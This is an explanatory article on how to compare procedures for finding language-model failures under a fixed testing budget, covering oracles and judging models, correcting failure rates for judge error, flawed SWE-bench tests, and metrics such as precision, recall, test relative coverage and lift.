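# Measuring how well a testing procedure finds language model failures under a fixed testing budget

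## Testing a language model with a limited number of runs

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text in reply to a prompt. Developers build these models into email assistants, coding tools and many other products. Before they release or change a product, they test it by giving the model inputs of the kind it will meet in use and checking its replies. They can't try every input, because each run takes time and money and a person or program must judge the result. Testers can choose inputs in many ways, from drawing them at random to asking a second model which ones look hard. Researchers compare these methods by the failures each finds within the same amount of testing, but different measures can rank the methods differently.

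### A prompt template and its tests

Developers often write a prompt as a template with gaps that the product fills in each time it calls the model. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of a template for answering invitations. Its fixed part tells the model to act as a skilful email writer and return only the email. The gaps take the text of the invitation, whether the sender of the reply intends to attend, and a personal message to include. The first row below is a shortened test case from the paper, and the other three are made-up test cases to go with it.

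| Invitation | Intention | Personal message |
|---|---|---|
| A wedding at the Garden Pavilion | Accept | Good wishes to the couple |
| A colleague's retirement dinner | Decline | Thanks for years of help |
| A child's birthday party | Accept, but leave early | A question about presents |
| A conference panel | Undecided until Friday | A question about travel costs |

Each row, together with a way of judging the reply, is a test input, or test. The pool is the full set of candidate tests, which might contain thousands of rows if the developer has collected them from users. A failure is a test whose result is wrong or unacceptable. For example, the model might accept the retirement dinner invitation on behalf of someone who wanted to decline, or add a paragraph explaining its choice of words. The oracle is whatever decides whether a result is a failure, and it can be a reference answer, a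 program, a person or a judging model. Many different emails would be good replies to the wedding invitation, so comparing the output with one reference email would not work, and a person or a model has to read it. Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using 46 other templates, for tasks with a known answer that a program can look for in the output.

A fault is an underlying cause that may produce many failures. If the model mishandles both the early departure and the undecided panellist, the cause may be that the template has no instruction for anything between yes and no, and adding one sentence might fix both. In conventional software, a programmer's mistake puts a fault into the code, and the program may fail when a run encounters it. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, doubted that anyone can count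 faults even there. Programmers recognise a fault by the change that removes it, so another team that made a different change could list different faults. Identifying a failure requires only a specification and a result to compare with it. Faults are even harder to count in prompts, because nobody has a precise definition of a fault in a paragraph of English. Yoon and colleagues therefore counted failures.

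The budget is the fixed amount of testing allowed, measured in executed tests unless stated otherwise. A testing procedure is a rule for choosing which test to run next, or which subset of tests to run.

### What limits the budget

A single short prompt is cheap to run, but agents cost more. In an agent, a model works through a task over many steps, reading files and running commands, and each step requires at least one call to the model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports leaderboard prices for one full pass over each of several benchmarks, which are fixed public sets of tasks. A pass over SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems for an agent to repair, cost between $715 and $935 for three frontier models. On the 517 tasks of SWE-bench Multimodal, the most expensive of the three cost $2,270. A team pays for another pass whenever it changes the prompt, the model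 or the software around the model, and 24 passes at $715 each cost more than $17,000.

These prices cover one run of each task, but a model can succeed on a task in one run and fail on it in the next. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (EvalEval Coalition, 2026) estimates that running each task eight times would raise the cost to roughly $320,000.

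Checking a language model's output can cost more than running the model. In PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce published machine-learning research, the Coalition puts a run at about $400 per paper. A small judging model adds $66 per paper, but a stronger judge would add about $830, twice the price of the run. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. An automated grader was faster and cheaper, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) point out in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* that it may take a security analyst to judge whether a model has correctly spotted a security flaw in unfamiliar code.

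The same number of tests can differ considerably in cost. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared procedures that each ran 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tasks cost $47 to run under one procedure and $80 under another, because the second selected for difficult tasks, on which agents tend to spend more.

In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that testers can't easily choose the size of the budget in advance. Testers miss failures if they run too few tests, and pay for checks that reveal little if they run too many. The paper proposes a stopping rule instead. If checking one input costs c and finding a fault is worth v, the tester stops once the estimated rate of new faults per checked input drops below c/v. At $2 a check and $40 a fault, the tester stops when the estimated rate falls below one new fault in 20 checks. Most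 comparisons of testing procedures take the simpler approach of fixing the number of tests beforehand and giving every procedure the same number.

### Selecting, ordering and generating tests

A tester whose pool of tests is too large to run in full can select a subset, or order the whole pool and run tests from the top until the budget runs out. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2007) surveys both approaches for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to check that the change has broken nothing. The survey uses "selection" only for picking the tests relevant to a change, but the word has since come to mean picking any subset. Selecting and ordering are closely related, since the first n tests of an ordering are also a selection of n tests.

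Ordering tests is not quite the same task as selecting them, because an ordering has to work for any budget, while a selection has to be good for only one value of n. Yoo and Harman illustrate the difference with a small example from Tallam and Gupta. Of six requirements to check, test t1 covers three, while t2, t3 and t4 cover two each and together cover all six. A tester who can run only one test should choose t1, but one who can run three should choose t2, t3 and t4, because t1 plus any two of the others covers only five requirements. No single ordering gives both testers their best choice. This conflict doesn't arise if every failing test counts as one failure, because putting all the failing tests first is then optimal at every budget. It does arise when tests overlap in what they reveal, for instance when the tester counts faults.

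Yoon and colleagues propose a form of adaptive random testing (ART), in which each new test should lie far from the earlier ones. Their procedure draws some candidates from the pool, measures how far each one's text is from the nearest test already run, runs the farthest candidate, and repeats until it has run N tests. It selects a subset when N is 50 and orders the whole pool when N is the pool's size. In one variant, the procedure measures distance only from tests that passed, so its next choice depends on the oracle's earlier verdicts. The procedures in *Evaluating More with Less* instead choose tests using the task descriptions and other information available before the agent is run, so the same order can be used for every agent on that benchmark.

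Instead of drawing on a finished pool, a program, often itself a language model, can generate new inputs for the template as testing goes on. Yoon and colleagues warn that existing tools don't guarantee that the generated inputs suit the template or differ much from one another. If a generator puts a cake recipe where the invitation should be, it is hard to say what a correct reply would look like, and so whether the model has failed. Some measures also require the total number of failures, which a researcher can count in a fixed pool by running every input afterwards. Because a generator can go on producing inputs indefinitely, nobody can say what share of all failures the tester has found.

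### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Frankl and colleagues distinguish two goals of testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for failures in order to remove their causes. In operational testing, the tester wants to know how reliable the program already is, and draws inputs with the same frequencies as in real use. The measure of reliability is the failure rate, θ. If Q(t) is the probability that input t comes up in use, θ is the sum of Q(t) over all the inputs that fail. When all tests in a pool count equally, θ is the number of failing tests divided by the size of the pool.

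The invitation template shows how much the two goals can differ. Suppose that only 1% of users are undecided about attending, and that the model mishandles every one of them. A debug tester who suspects this weakness will write undecided cases, and all of them will fail. An operational tester will see about one such case in a hundred. Both testers are acting sensibly, but the many failures the debug tester finds come from a weakness that adds only 0.01 to θ. Frankl and colleagues' main caution about debug testing is that a tester can devote test and repair effort to failures that hardly ever occur in operation.

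Tests on agents also show that a procedure can find many failures but estimate the failure rate poorly. In experiments by Asgari and colleagues, an agent running GPT 5.2 Codex failed 136 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 27.2%. When a judging model picked the 100 tasks it rated hardest, the agent failed 53 of them, nearly double the 27 or so expected in a random 100. Using 53% as an estimate of the failure rate θ would give an error of almost 26 percentage points. Another procedure, which takes tasks in turn from different categories, came within 0.8 points of the true rate with 100 tasks.

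This trade-off does not always occur. In the study of code models by Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, statistical sampling procedures made the estimates more robust without systematically finding fewer failures. Statisticians can also correct an estimate from a deliberately skewed sample if they know how likely each test was to be selected. But a raw count of failures found under a budget measures success at the first goal, and a procedure that scores well on it may estimate θ poorly.

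### From random testing to agents

These measures predate language models. Engineers examined random testing of hardware in the 1970s, and in 1984 Duran and Ntafos studied it for software as an alternative to methods that divide the possible inputs into groups and test each group. According to Frankl and colleagues, early comparisons used the probability that a set of tests would reveal at least one failure, and some later ones used the expected number of failures. Adaptive random testing (ART) appeared in 2001. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* that its inventors started from the observation that inputs which make a program fail tend to lie close together. An input far from those that passed is therefore more likely to fail than one near them.

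Research on regression testing introduced the question of test order. Different orderings of the same suite find the same faults once every test has run, so researchers needed to measure how early each ordering finds them. The most widely used measure is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD).

Around 2019, researchers began to pursue both goals for neural networks, and most of the experiments used image classifiers. Correct labels for the inputs were usually the scarce resource. Aghababaeyan (2023), in *DeepGD*, notes that labelling is expensive manual work and may take several experts to get right. *DeepGini* (2019) puts the inputs the network is least certain about first, so that people with limited time label as many misclassified ones as possible. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) addresses the other goal, estimating a network's actual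 performance precisely from a small number of labels.

Researchers then turned to language models. In 2025, Yoon and colleagues applied ART to prompt templates and scored it with a version of APFD that counts failures instead of faults. In 2026, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella repeated the image-classifier experiments on 17 models that classify code, and only some of the earlier findings held up. *Evaluating More with Less* used ten agent benchmarks later that year. Many of the older methods could not be used on agents without changes, because they rely on a network's probabilities or internal activity, which developers of closed models often don't release.

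### Two procedures on the same 20 tests

Suppose the invitation template has a pool of 20 tests, of which 5 fail, so that θ is 0.25. The oracle makes no mistakes, every test costs the same, and each failure counts once. Two testing procedures put the 20 tests in different orders. Procedure A meets the failures at positions 1, 2, 3, 15 and 20, and procedure B meets them at positions 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. With F for a failing test and a dot for a passing one, the two lists look like this:

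```
position     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20
procedure A  F  F  F  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  F  .  .  .  .  F
procedure B  .  .  .  F  F  F  F  F  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

With A, the tester finds a failure to repair on the first run, but then sees eleven passes in a row and doesn't find the last failure until the end of the pool. With B, the first three runs pass, and a tester who stopped there would think the template was sound. The next five runs would find every failure. Both procedures find the same five failures if the tester runs all 20 tests, so the question is which is better for a tester who can't.

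## Deciding whether a test has failed

The two lists of 20 tests record the oracle's verdicts, and the example assumed that every verdict was right. Suppose instead that the first three tests on A's list produced good emails, which the oracle wrongly rejected. The pool then has two real failures instead of five, and θ drops from 0.25 to 0.10. Procedure A reaches those two failures at positions 15 and 20, while B reaches both by position 8, since it runs all five rejected tests between positions 4 and 8. A looked like the better choice for a tester who could run only three tests, but those three tests would have found no real failures.

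### Reference answers and executable checks

The oracle that needs the least computation compares the output with a reference answer. Yoon and colleagues made this comparison easy to automate with prompts that tell the model to finish with a phrase such as "The answer is". Someone has to supply the reference answers, but each check then takes almost no computation.

Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected way. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports a test on 50,000 answers that another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had accepted as correct. A rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them, while a model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. Some of the rejected answers may have been wrong, because Gemini can make mistakes too. Lists and free text caused the most trouble, but the rules could also fail on multiple-choice questions if the answer spelled out the option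 instead of giving its letter. Reading a reference answer directly can also alter its mathematical expression, so the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) advises wrapping the answer in the markup the checker expects. Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. For example, one that looks for "12" anywhere in the output will accept "120".

For code, the oracle can run the output. Each SWE-bench Verified task includes some tests that fail on the original code and should pass after the agent's fix, and others that should pass both before and after it. The tests come from the projects' own histories, so the checks need only computer time.

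A patch, or proposed change to the code, can pass these tests and still be unacceptable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. They would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written. The badly written ones count as failures only if the tester wants code that a project would accept, rather than code that just works.

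### People and judging models

People can judge outputs that no program can check, but they disagree with one another. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without revealing who wrote which. The maintainers accepted only 68%. They rated about 85% of the 47 as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably over minor changes. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%.

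A judging model's score is much cheaper than a trusted label, which cost about 16 times as much in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, concludes that judging models tend to accept too much. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one judging model had a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2%. Some accept outputs with no content. A tester who relies on a lenient judge will miss failures. Other judges are too strict and report failures that never happened. One rejected 39.2% of correct answers, though it accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers that researchers had made by corrupting correct ones.

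### The failure rate an imperfect oracle reports

Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the oracle reports as failures, and specificity is the share of acceptable results that it passes. The observed failure rate adds the real failures it catches to the acceptable results it wrongly rejects:

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

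Suppose that θ is 1%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 97%. In 10,000 tests, the expected counts are:

| | Oracle reports a failure | Oracle reports a pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable result | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

The observed failure rate is 3.87%, nearly four times the true rate, and only 90 of the 387 reported failures (23%) are real. The oracle is right about 97% of the time, but acceptable results outnumber failures 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more false reports than true ones.

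The same oracle does much better when failures are common. At θ = 27.2%, the rate for the GPT 5.2 Codex agent on SWE-bench Verified, it would report 26.7%, and 92% of its reports would be real. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of error cancel. For this oracle it is a failure rate of about 23%. Below that the observed rate is too high, and above it too low. (Their paper counts a correct answer as the positive result, so sensitivity and specificity swap places there.)

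### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows the oracle's error rates can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.01. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula corrects only the overall rate, so the tester still doesn't know which 90 of the 387 reports are real.

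To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the tester needs a calibration set, a sample of results that have both a trusted label and the oracle's verdict. When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate can make the corrected failure rate badly wrong. If the true specificity is 97% but the tester estimates 98%, the corrected rate is 2.1%, more than double the true rate of 1%. An estimate of 96% gives a negative rate. Estimating sensitivity at 80% instead of 90% changes the corrected rate only from 1% to 1.13%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors about acceptable results also matter most in its own method when failures are rare. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,100 acceptable results with trusted labels.

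Negative estimates come up in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar, and corrected the rate of similar pairs using 164 pairs with known answers. Specificity was 96.8%, so the corrected rate was negative whenever GPT-5.4 labeled fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, and the paper set it to zero in those cases.

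Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the calibration set. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost always missed it. The corrected intervals can be wide. They were 18 to 27 percentage points wide when GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two chatbots gave the better reply.

A tester with trusted labels could skip the judge and count the failures in those labels directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using, assuming that its verdicts are free and unlimited. For the oracle in the example, their formula gives the corrected estimate about four times the variance of a direct count from the same number of labels. At θ = 1%, an oracle with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both above 99% to give a lower variance than the direct count. None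 of the seven judges they tried on the chatbot comparisons was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

Better statistical methods help somewhat. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the trusted labels. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also allowed the judge's reliability to vary with its confidence. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether the failure rate is below a set limit. Their method converts that limit into a limit on the observed rate, then tightens it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With the example's oracle, a limit of 1% becomes 3.87% before tightening. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judged results, a test given the judge's true error rates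 was better able to confirm that a good model met the limit than any practical method they compared.

The correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the results the tester wants to correct. A difference in the failure rate alone does no harm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge can be much worse at grading one model than another. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

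The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, explains much of this. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. The denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Another method, PPI++, starts from the trusted labels for each model and gives the judge less weight the worse the judge is. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each model and making weaker claims when it is small or differs between models.

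### When a search for failures finds the oracle's mistakes

The same problem affects comparisons of testing procedures, because each procedure runs different tests and the oracle may err more often on some sets of tests than on others. Suppose two procedures each run 100 tests. The first selects hard inputs, and 10 of its tests really fail. The oracle from the example would report about 12 failures, 9 of them real. The second selects unusual inputs, whose answers come in odd formats, and the oracle wrongly rejects 20% of the acceptable answers. Even if only one of its tests really fails, the oracle would report about 21 failures. A detection curve, which plots the failures found against the tests executed, would therefore rise faster for the second procedure, even though it produced a tenth as many real failures.

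A procedure that uses earlier verdicts to choose new tests can make this worse. Yoon and colleagues' variant, for example, avoids inputs similar only to tests that passed. If the oracle wrongly rejects results from a group of similar inputs, the variant doesn't learn to avoid that group and can keep returning to it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a clear case of failures that come from the oracle. OpenAI audited the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

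In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a tool called pyreverse read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had left out. The original patch for one of these tasks fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. These flaws remained even though three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to catch them before OpenAI chose the benchmark's 500.

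OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, or 59.4%, but it audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so this isn't the share for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. However, a procedure designed to find failures also tends to select tasks that models often fail. Asgari and colleagues counted failures using the benchmark's own tests, so the 53 failures that their judging model helped find in 100 tasks may include correct solutions that the tests rejected. The 82 flawed tasks could account for at most 60% of the agent's 136 failures. The real share is probably lower, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of information from the model's training data.

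METR's evidence suggests fewer wrongful rejections. In its study, maintainers reviewed patches for 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found valid patches for only one task. The sample is small, consistent with a true share of such tasks as high as 19%, and covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The two studies also counted different things, because METR would not count it as a mistake if a flawed test rejected a patch that was wrong anyway.

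The benchmark that OpenAI recommended instead, SWE-Bench Pro, has similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task whose tests came from a buggy version of the project. The function should report whether a number is missing from a list, but the tests expect it to answer "no" for the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3, so an agent that writes the function correctly fails.

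Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, used a judging model to check SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts on 30 random tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If those figures are right, an agent that really failed 20% of tasks would appear to fail 37.5%, and about half of its reported failures would be correct solutions.

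The direct remedy is to recheck the reported failures with a more reliable oracle. In the earlier example, this would take 387 careful checks instead of 10,000 and would separate the 90 real failures from the false ones. The tester also has to recheck a random sample of the passes to estimate how many failures the first oracle missed.

### Turning several runs into one verdict

Even a perfect oracle may give different verdicts on repeated runs of one test, so the tester needs a rule for combining them. Yoon and colleagues run each test n times and compute its correctness ratio, the number of correct outputs divided by n. The test passes if the ratio is at least a threshold, which they set at 0.5. Asgari and colleagues use the same cut-off when a benchmark reports a success rate over repeated runs. Suppose the model answers each of the four invitations ten times:

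| Invitation | Correct replies out of 10 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 10 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Retirement dinner | 9 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Birthday party | 5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Conference panel | 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The model behaves the same way in all three columns, but the failure rate goes from 25% to 50% to 75%. Procedures that find inputs on which the model is unreliable score better with a higher threshold, because a lower one counts only inputs that the model usually gets wrong. A threshold of 0.5 may suit a product whose users read each draft and can ask for another. If the product sends emails without a person checking them, one wrong reply in ten is a serious problem, so the threshold should be close to 1.

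The verdict also depends on the number of runs and the threshold. A test that the model gets right 80% of the time has a 94% chance of passing in five runs at a threshold of 0.5, but only a 33% chance at a threshold of 1. With an even number of runs, ties count as passes at 0.5, so a test with a 40% success rate passes 64% of the time with two runs and 35% of the time with three. Each repeat also uses budget that could go to a new input.

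A strict threshold also magnifies the oracle's random errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of acceptable replies, independently in each run, then a test that the model always gets right has a 26% chance of at least one rejection in ten runs, which is enough to fail it at a threshold of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, failing it would take six wrong rejections, which almost never happens. But repeated runs don't help when the check itself is wrong. For example, a solution to the pyreverse task that uses another function name will fail every time.

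## Failure counts and percentages at a fixed budget

When every executed test has a verdict, the simplest score for a testing procedure is the number of failures it found. Studies often report a percentage instead, but they don't all divide by the same number. For example, an agent failed 136 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 53 of the 100 that a judging model rated hardest. The score for testing those 100 tasks could be 53%, the share of them the agent failed, or 39%, the share of all 136 failures that they contain. Yoon and colleagues plot the share of all failures found, so a random half of the pool scores about 50% whether the model fails often or rarely.

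### Four ratios from one count

Let N be the number of tests in the pool and F the number of them that fail, so that θ = F/N. If a procedure finds f failures with a budget of b tests, then:

precision = f / b

recall = f / F

test relative coverage = f / (the smaller of b and F)

lift = f / (bθ)

Precision is the share of executed tests that failed, and recall is the share of all failures that the tests revealed. Test relative coverage compares f with the most failures any procedure could have found, which is the smaller of the number of tests in the budget and the number of failures in the pool. Lift compares f with bθ, the average number of failures that b randomly chosen tests would reveal.

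Procedures A and B from the earlier example share a pool of 20 tests, 5 of which are failures. A finds the failures at positions 1, 2, 3, 15 and 20, and B finds them at positions 4 to 8.

| | A, 5 tests | B, 5 tests | Random, 5 tests | A, 10 tests | B, 10 tests | Random, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Precision | 60% | 40% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 25% |
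| Recall | 60% | 40% | 25% | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Test relative coverage | 60% | 40% | 25% | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Lift | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |

At a budget of 5, precision, recall and test relative coverage are equal because the budget equals the number of failures. The next five tests under A all pass, which halves its precision but leaves its recall at 60%.

A does better than B on every measure in the table at 5 tests, and B does better at 10. At each budget, the measures must rank the procedures in the same order, because each ratio divides f by a number that is the same for both. The rankings can differ only when someone combines or compares results from different budgets, pools or models.

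Studies do this all the time. Asgari and colleagues, for example, averaged failure counts over several code models. Two of these models judged whether pairs of code fragments do the same thing, on a pool of 415,416 pairs. ModernBERT got 99% of the pairs right and UniXCoder about 66%, so 200 random tests would find about 2 failures in the first model and 69 in the second. Suppose that procedure C does well on ModernBERT and no better than random on UniXCoder, while procedure D does the reverse:

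| | Failures in ModernBERT | Failures in UniXCoder | Average count | Average precision | Average recall | Average lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (made up) | 20 | 69 | 44.5 | 22% | 0.26% | 5.5 |
| D (made up) | 2 | 100 | 51 | 26% | 0.06% | 1.2 |

D is ahead on count and precision, and C is far ahead on recall and lift. Average count depends mostly on the models that fail often, since they have the most failures to find. Average lift depends more on the models that rarely fail, since finding a few more failures can multiply their score.

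### Recall when the budget is small

The recall figures in that table are tiny, although C found ten times as many failures in ModernBERT as random selection would have. The pool holds more than 4,000 of ModernBERT's failures, so recall would have been under 5% even if all 200 tests had failed.

Recall barely separates procedures when the budget is much smaller than the number of failures. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TestRank*, proposed test relative coverage, under another name, to address this. In their example, 2,000 of 10,000 inputs are failures and the budget is 100, so recall can only range from 0% to 5%. Test relative coverage divides the number of failures found by the budget of 100 instead of by 2,000, so scores can range from 0% to 100%. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization*, describe the measure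 as the gap between a procedure and an ideal one at the same budget.

Test relative coverage equals precision while the budget b is smaller than the number of failures F, and equals recall once b is larger. This can make it fall and then rise as the budget grows. A good procedure runs its most promising tests first, so its precision tends to decline, but after b passes F the denominator stops growing and each new failure raises the score. Under A, test relative coverage is 100% for the first three tests and drops to 60% by the fifth, because the fourth and fifth tests pass. It stays at 60% until it rises to 80% at test 15 and 100% at test 20. *TestRank* reports the same pattern for most of the procedures it tried on image classifiers.

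The switch between precision and recall also affects comparisons between datasets. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured test relative coverage at budgets from 1% to 90% of each pool. Its classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, got 1,970 of 10,000 images wrong. A 10% budget allows 1,000 tests, fewer than the number of failures, so the score is precision, and random choice scores about 20%. Its classifier for DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, got only about 680 of 70,000 wrong. A 10% budget there allows 7,000 tests, more than the number of failures, so the score is recall, and random choice scores 10%. A score of 20% would therefore be no better than chance on CIFAR-10 but twice as good as chance on DBPedia.

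Setting the budget as a share of the pool also makes the amount of work depend on the pool's size. Asgari and colleagues used fixed numbers of tests for this reason, arguing that the time experts have to inspect results is usually the limited resource. Their main budget of 200 tests was 16% of the pool for one task and 0.05% for another. Recall isn't comparable between those two tasks, because random selection would on average have a recall equal to those percentages.

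### What a tester can compute during testing

A tester can compute the failure count and precision as soon as the executed tests have verdicts. Recall also requires F, which a tester can know exactly only by running and judging the whole pool, and a tester whose budget covered that wouldn't need to select tests. After five tests under A, the tester knows of three failures and two passes. The other 15 tests might all pass or all fail, so recall could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

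Researchers can compute recall because they use pools whose results they already have or can obtain. Asgari and colleagues, for example, had a reference label for every input but withheld the labels from the selection procedures and used them only for scoring.

Calculating test relative coverage also requires knowing F, unless the tester has good reason to think that the pool contains at least b failures, in which case it equals precision. Lift requires θ, which a tester can estimate, with some uncertainty, by using part of the budget on a random sample. If a study reports f, b, N and F, readers can calculate all four ratios themselves.

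### What a random choice of tests would find

Random testing is the usual baseline because it uses no information about which tests are likely to fail. If every set of b tests is equally likely, each chosen test has probability θ of being a failure, so the expected number of failures is bθ. In experiments by Asgari and colleagues, nine of the models looked for technical debt, meaning shortcuts in code that make it harder to maintain, and got an average of 39.7% of the inputs wrong. The formula gives 79 failures in 200 random tests, and random sampling found about 80.

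A single random selection can find more or fewer failures than bθ, so a comparison also needs the variance. If the draws were independent, each would have variance θ(1 − θ), and the count would have variance bθ(1 − θ). But a tester doesn't normally run the same test twice, and drawing one failure leaves fewer for the other draws. The probability that two particular draws are both failures is θ(F − 1)/(N − 1), slightly less than θ². The difference gives each pair of draws a covariance of −θ(1 − θ)/(N − 1). There are b(b − 1) ordered pairs, so:

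variance = bθ(1 − θ) − b(b − 1)θ(1 − θ)/(N − 1) = bθ(1 − θ)(N − b)/(N − 1)

The counts follow a hypergeometric distribution. The last factor makes little difference when the pool is much larger than the budget. It is zero when b = N, because running the whole pool always finds the same failures.

For the pool of 20 tests, a random choice of 5 finds 1.25 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.86. A random choice of 10 finds 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.99. In both cases the standard deviation is large compared with the gaps between procedures:

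| | Failures found | Chance that a random choice finds at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| A, 5 tests | 3 | 7% |
| B, 5 tests | 2 | 37% |
| A, 10 tests | 3 | 50% |
| B, 10 tests | 5 | 1.6% |

B's result at 10 tests would be unlikely to occur by luck. A's result at 10 tests is no evidence of skill, even though its recall of 60% and lift of 1.2 look better than random.

Each percentage has a different baseline under random testing. Average precision is θ, and average recall is b/N. Average test relative coverage is θ up to a budget of F and b/N after that. In *TestRank*, random selection had an average test relative coverage of 30.15% on one classifier, over budgets no larger than the number of failures. A reader might take that for a modest success, but it is close to the baseline, since the classifier got 29.9% of a separate set of images wrong.

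### Comparing models that fail at different rates

Random testing averages a lift of 1 on every model, but the highest possible lift depends on the failure rate, which can make it unfair to compare procedures tested on different models by their lift. When the budget b is no larger than F, a perfect procedure finds b failures, so its lift is b/(bθ), or 1/θ. With a larger budget, it finds all F failures, and its lift is N/b.

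Yang and colleagues tested graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. One network misclassified 49% of images in a dataset from Flickr, and another of the same design misclassified 6% of posts in a dataset from Reddit. At small budgets, a procedure can therefore find at most about 2 times as many failures as random testing on the Flickr dataset (a lift of 2) and about 16 times as many on the Reddit one.

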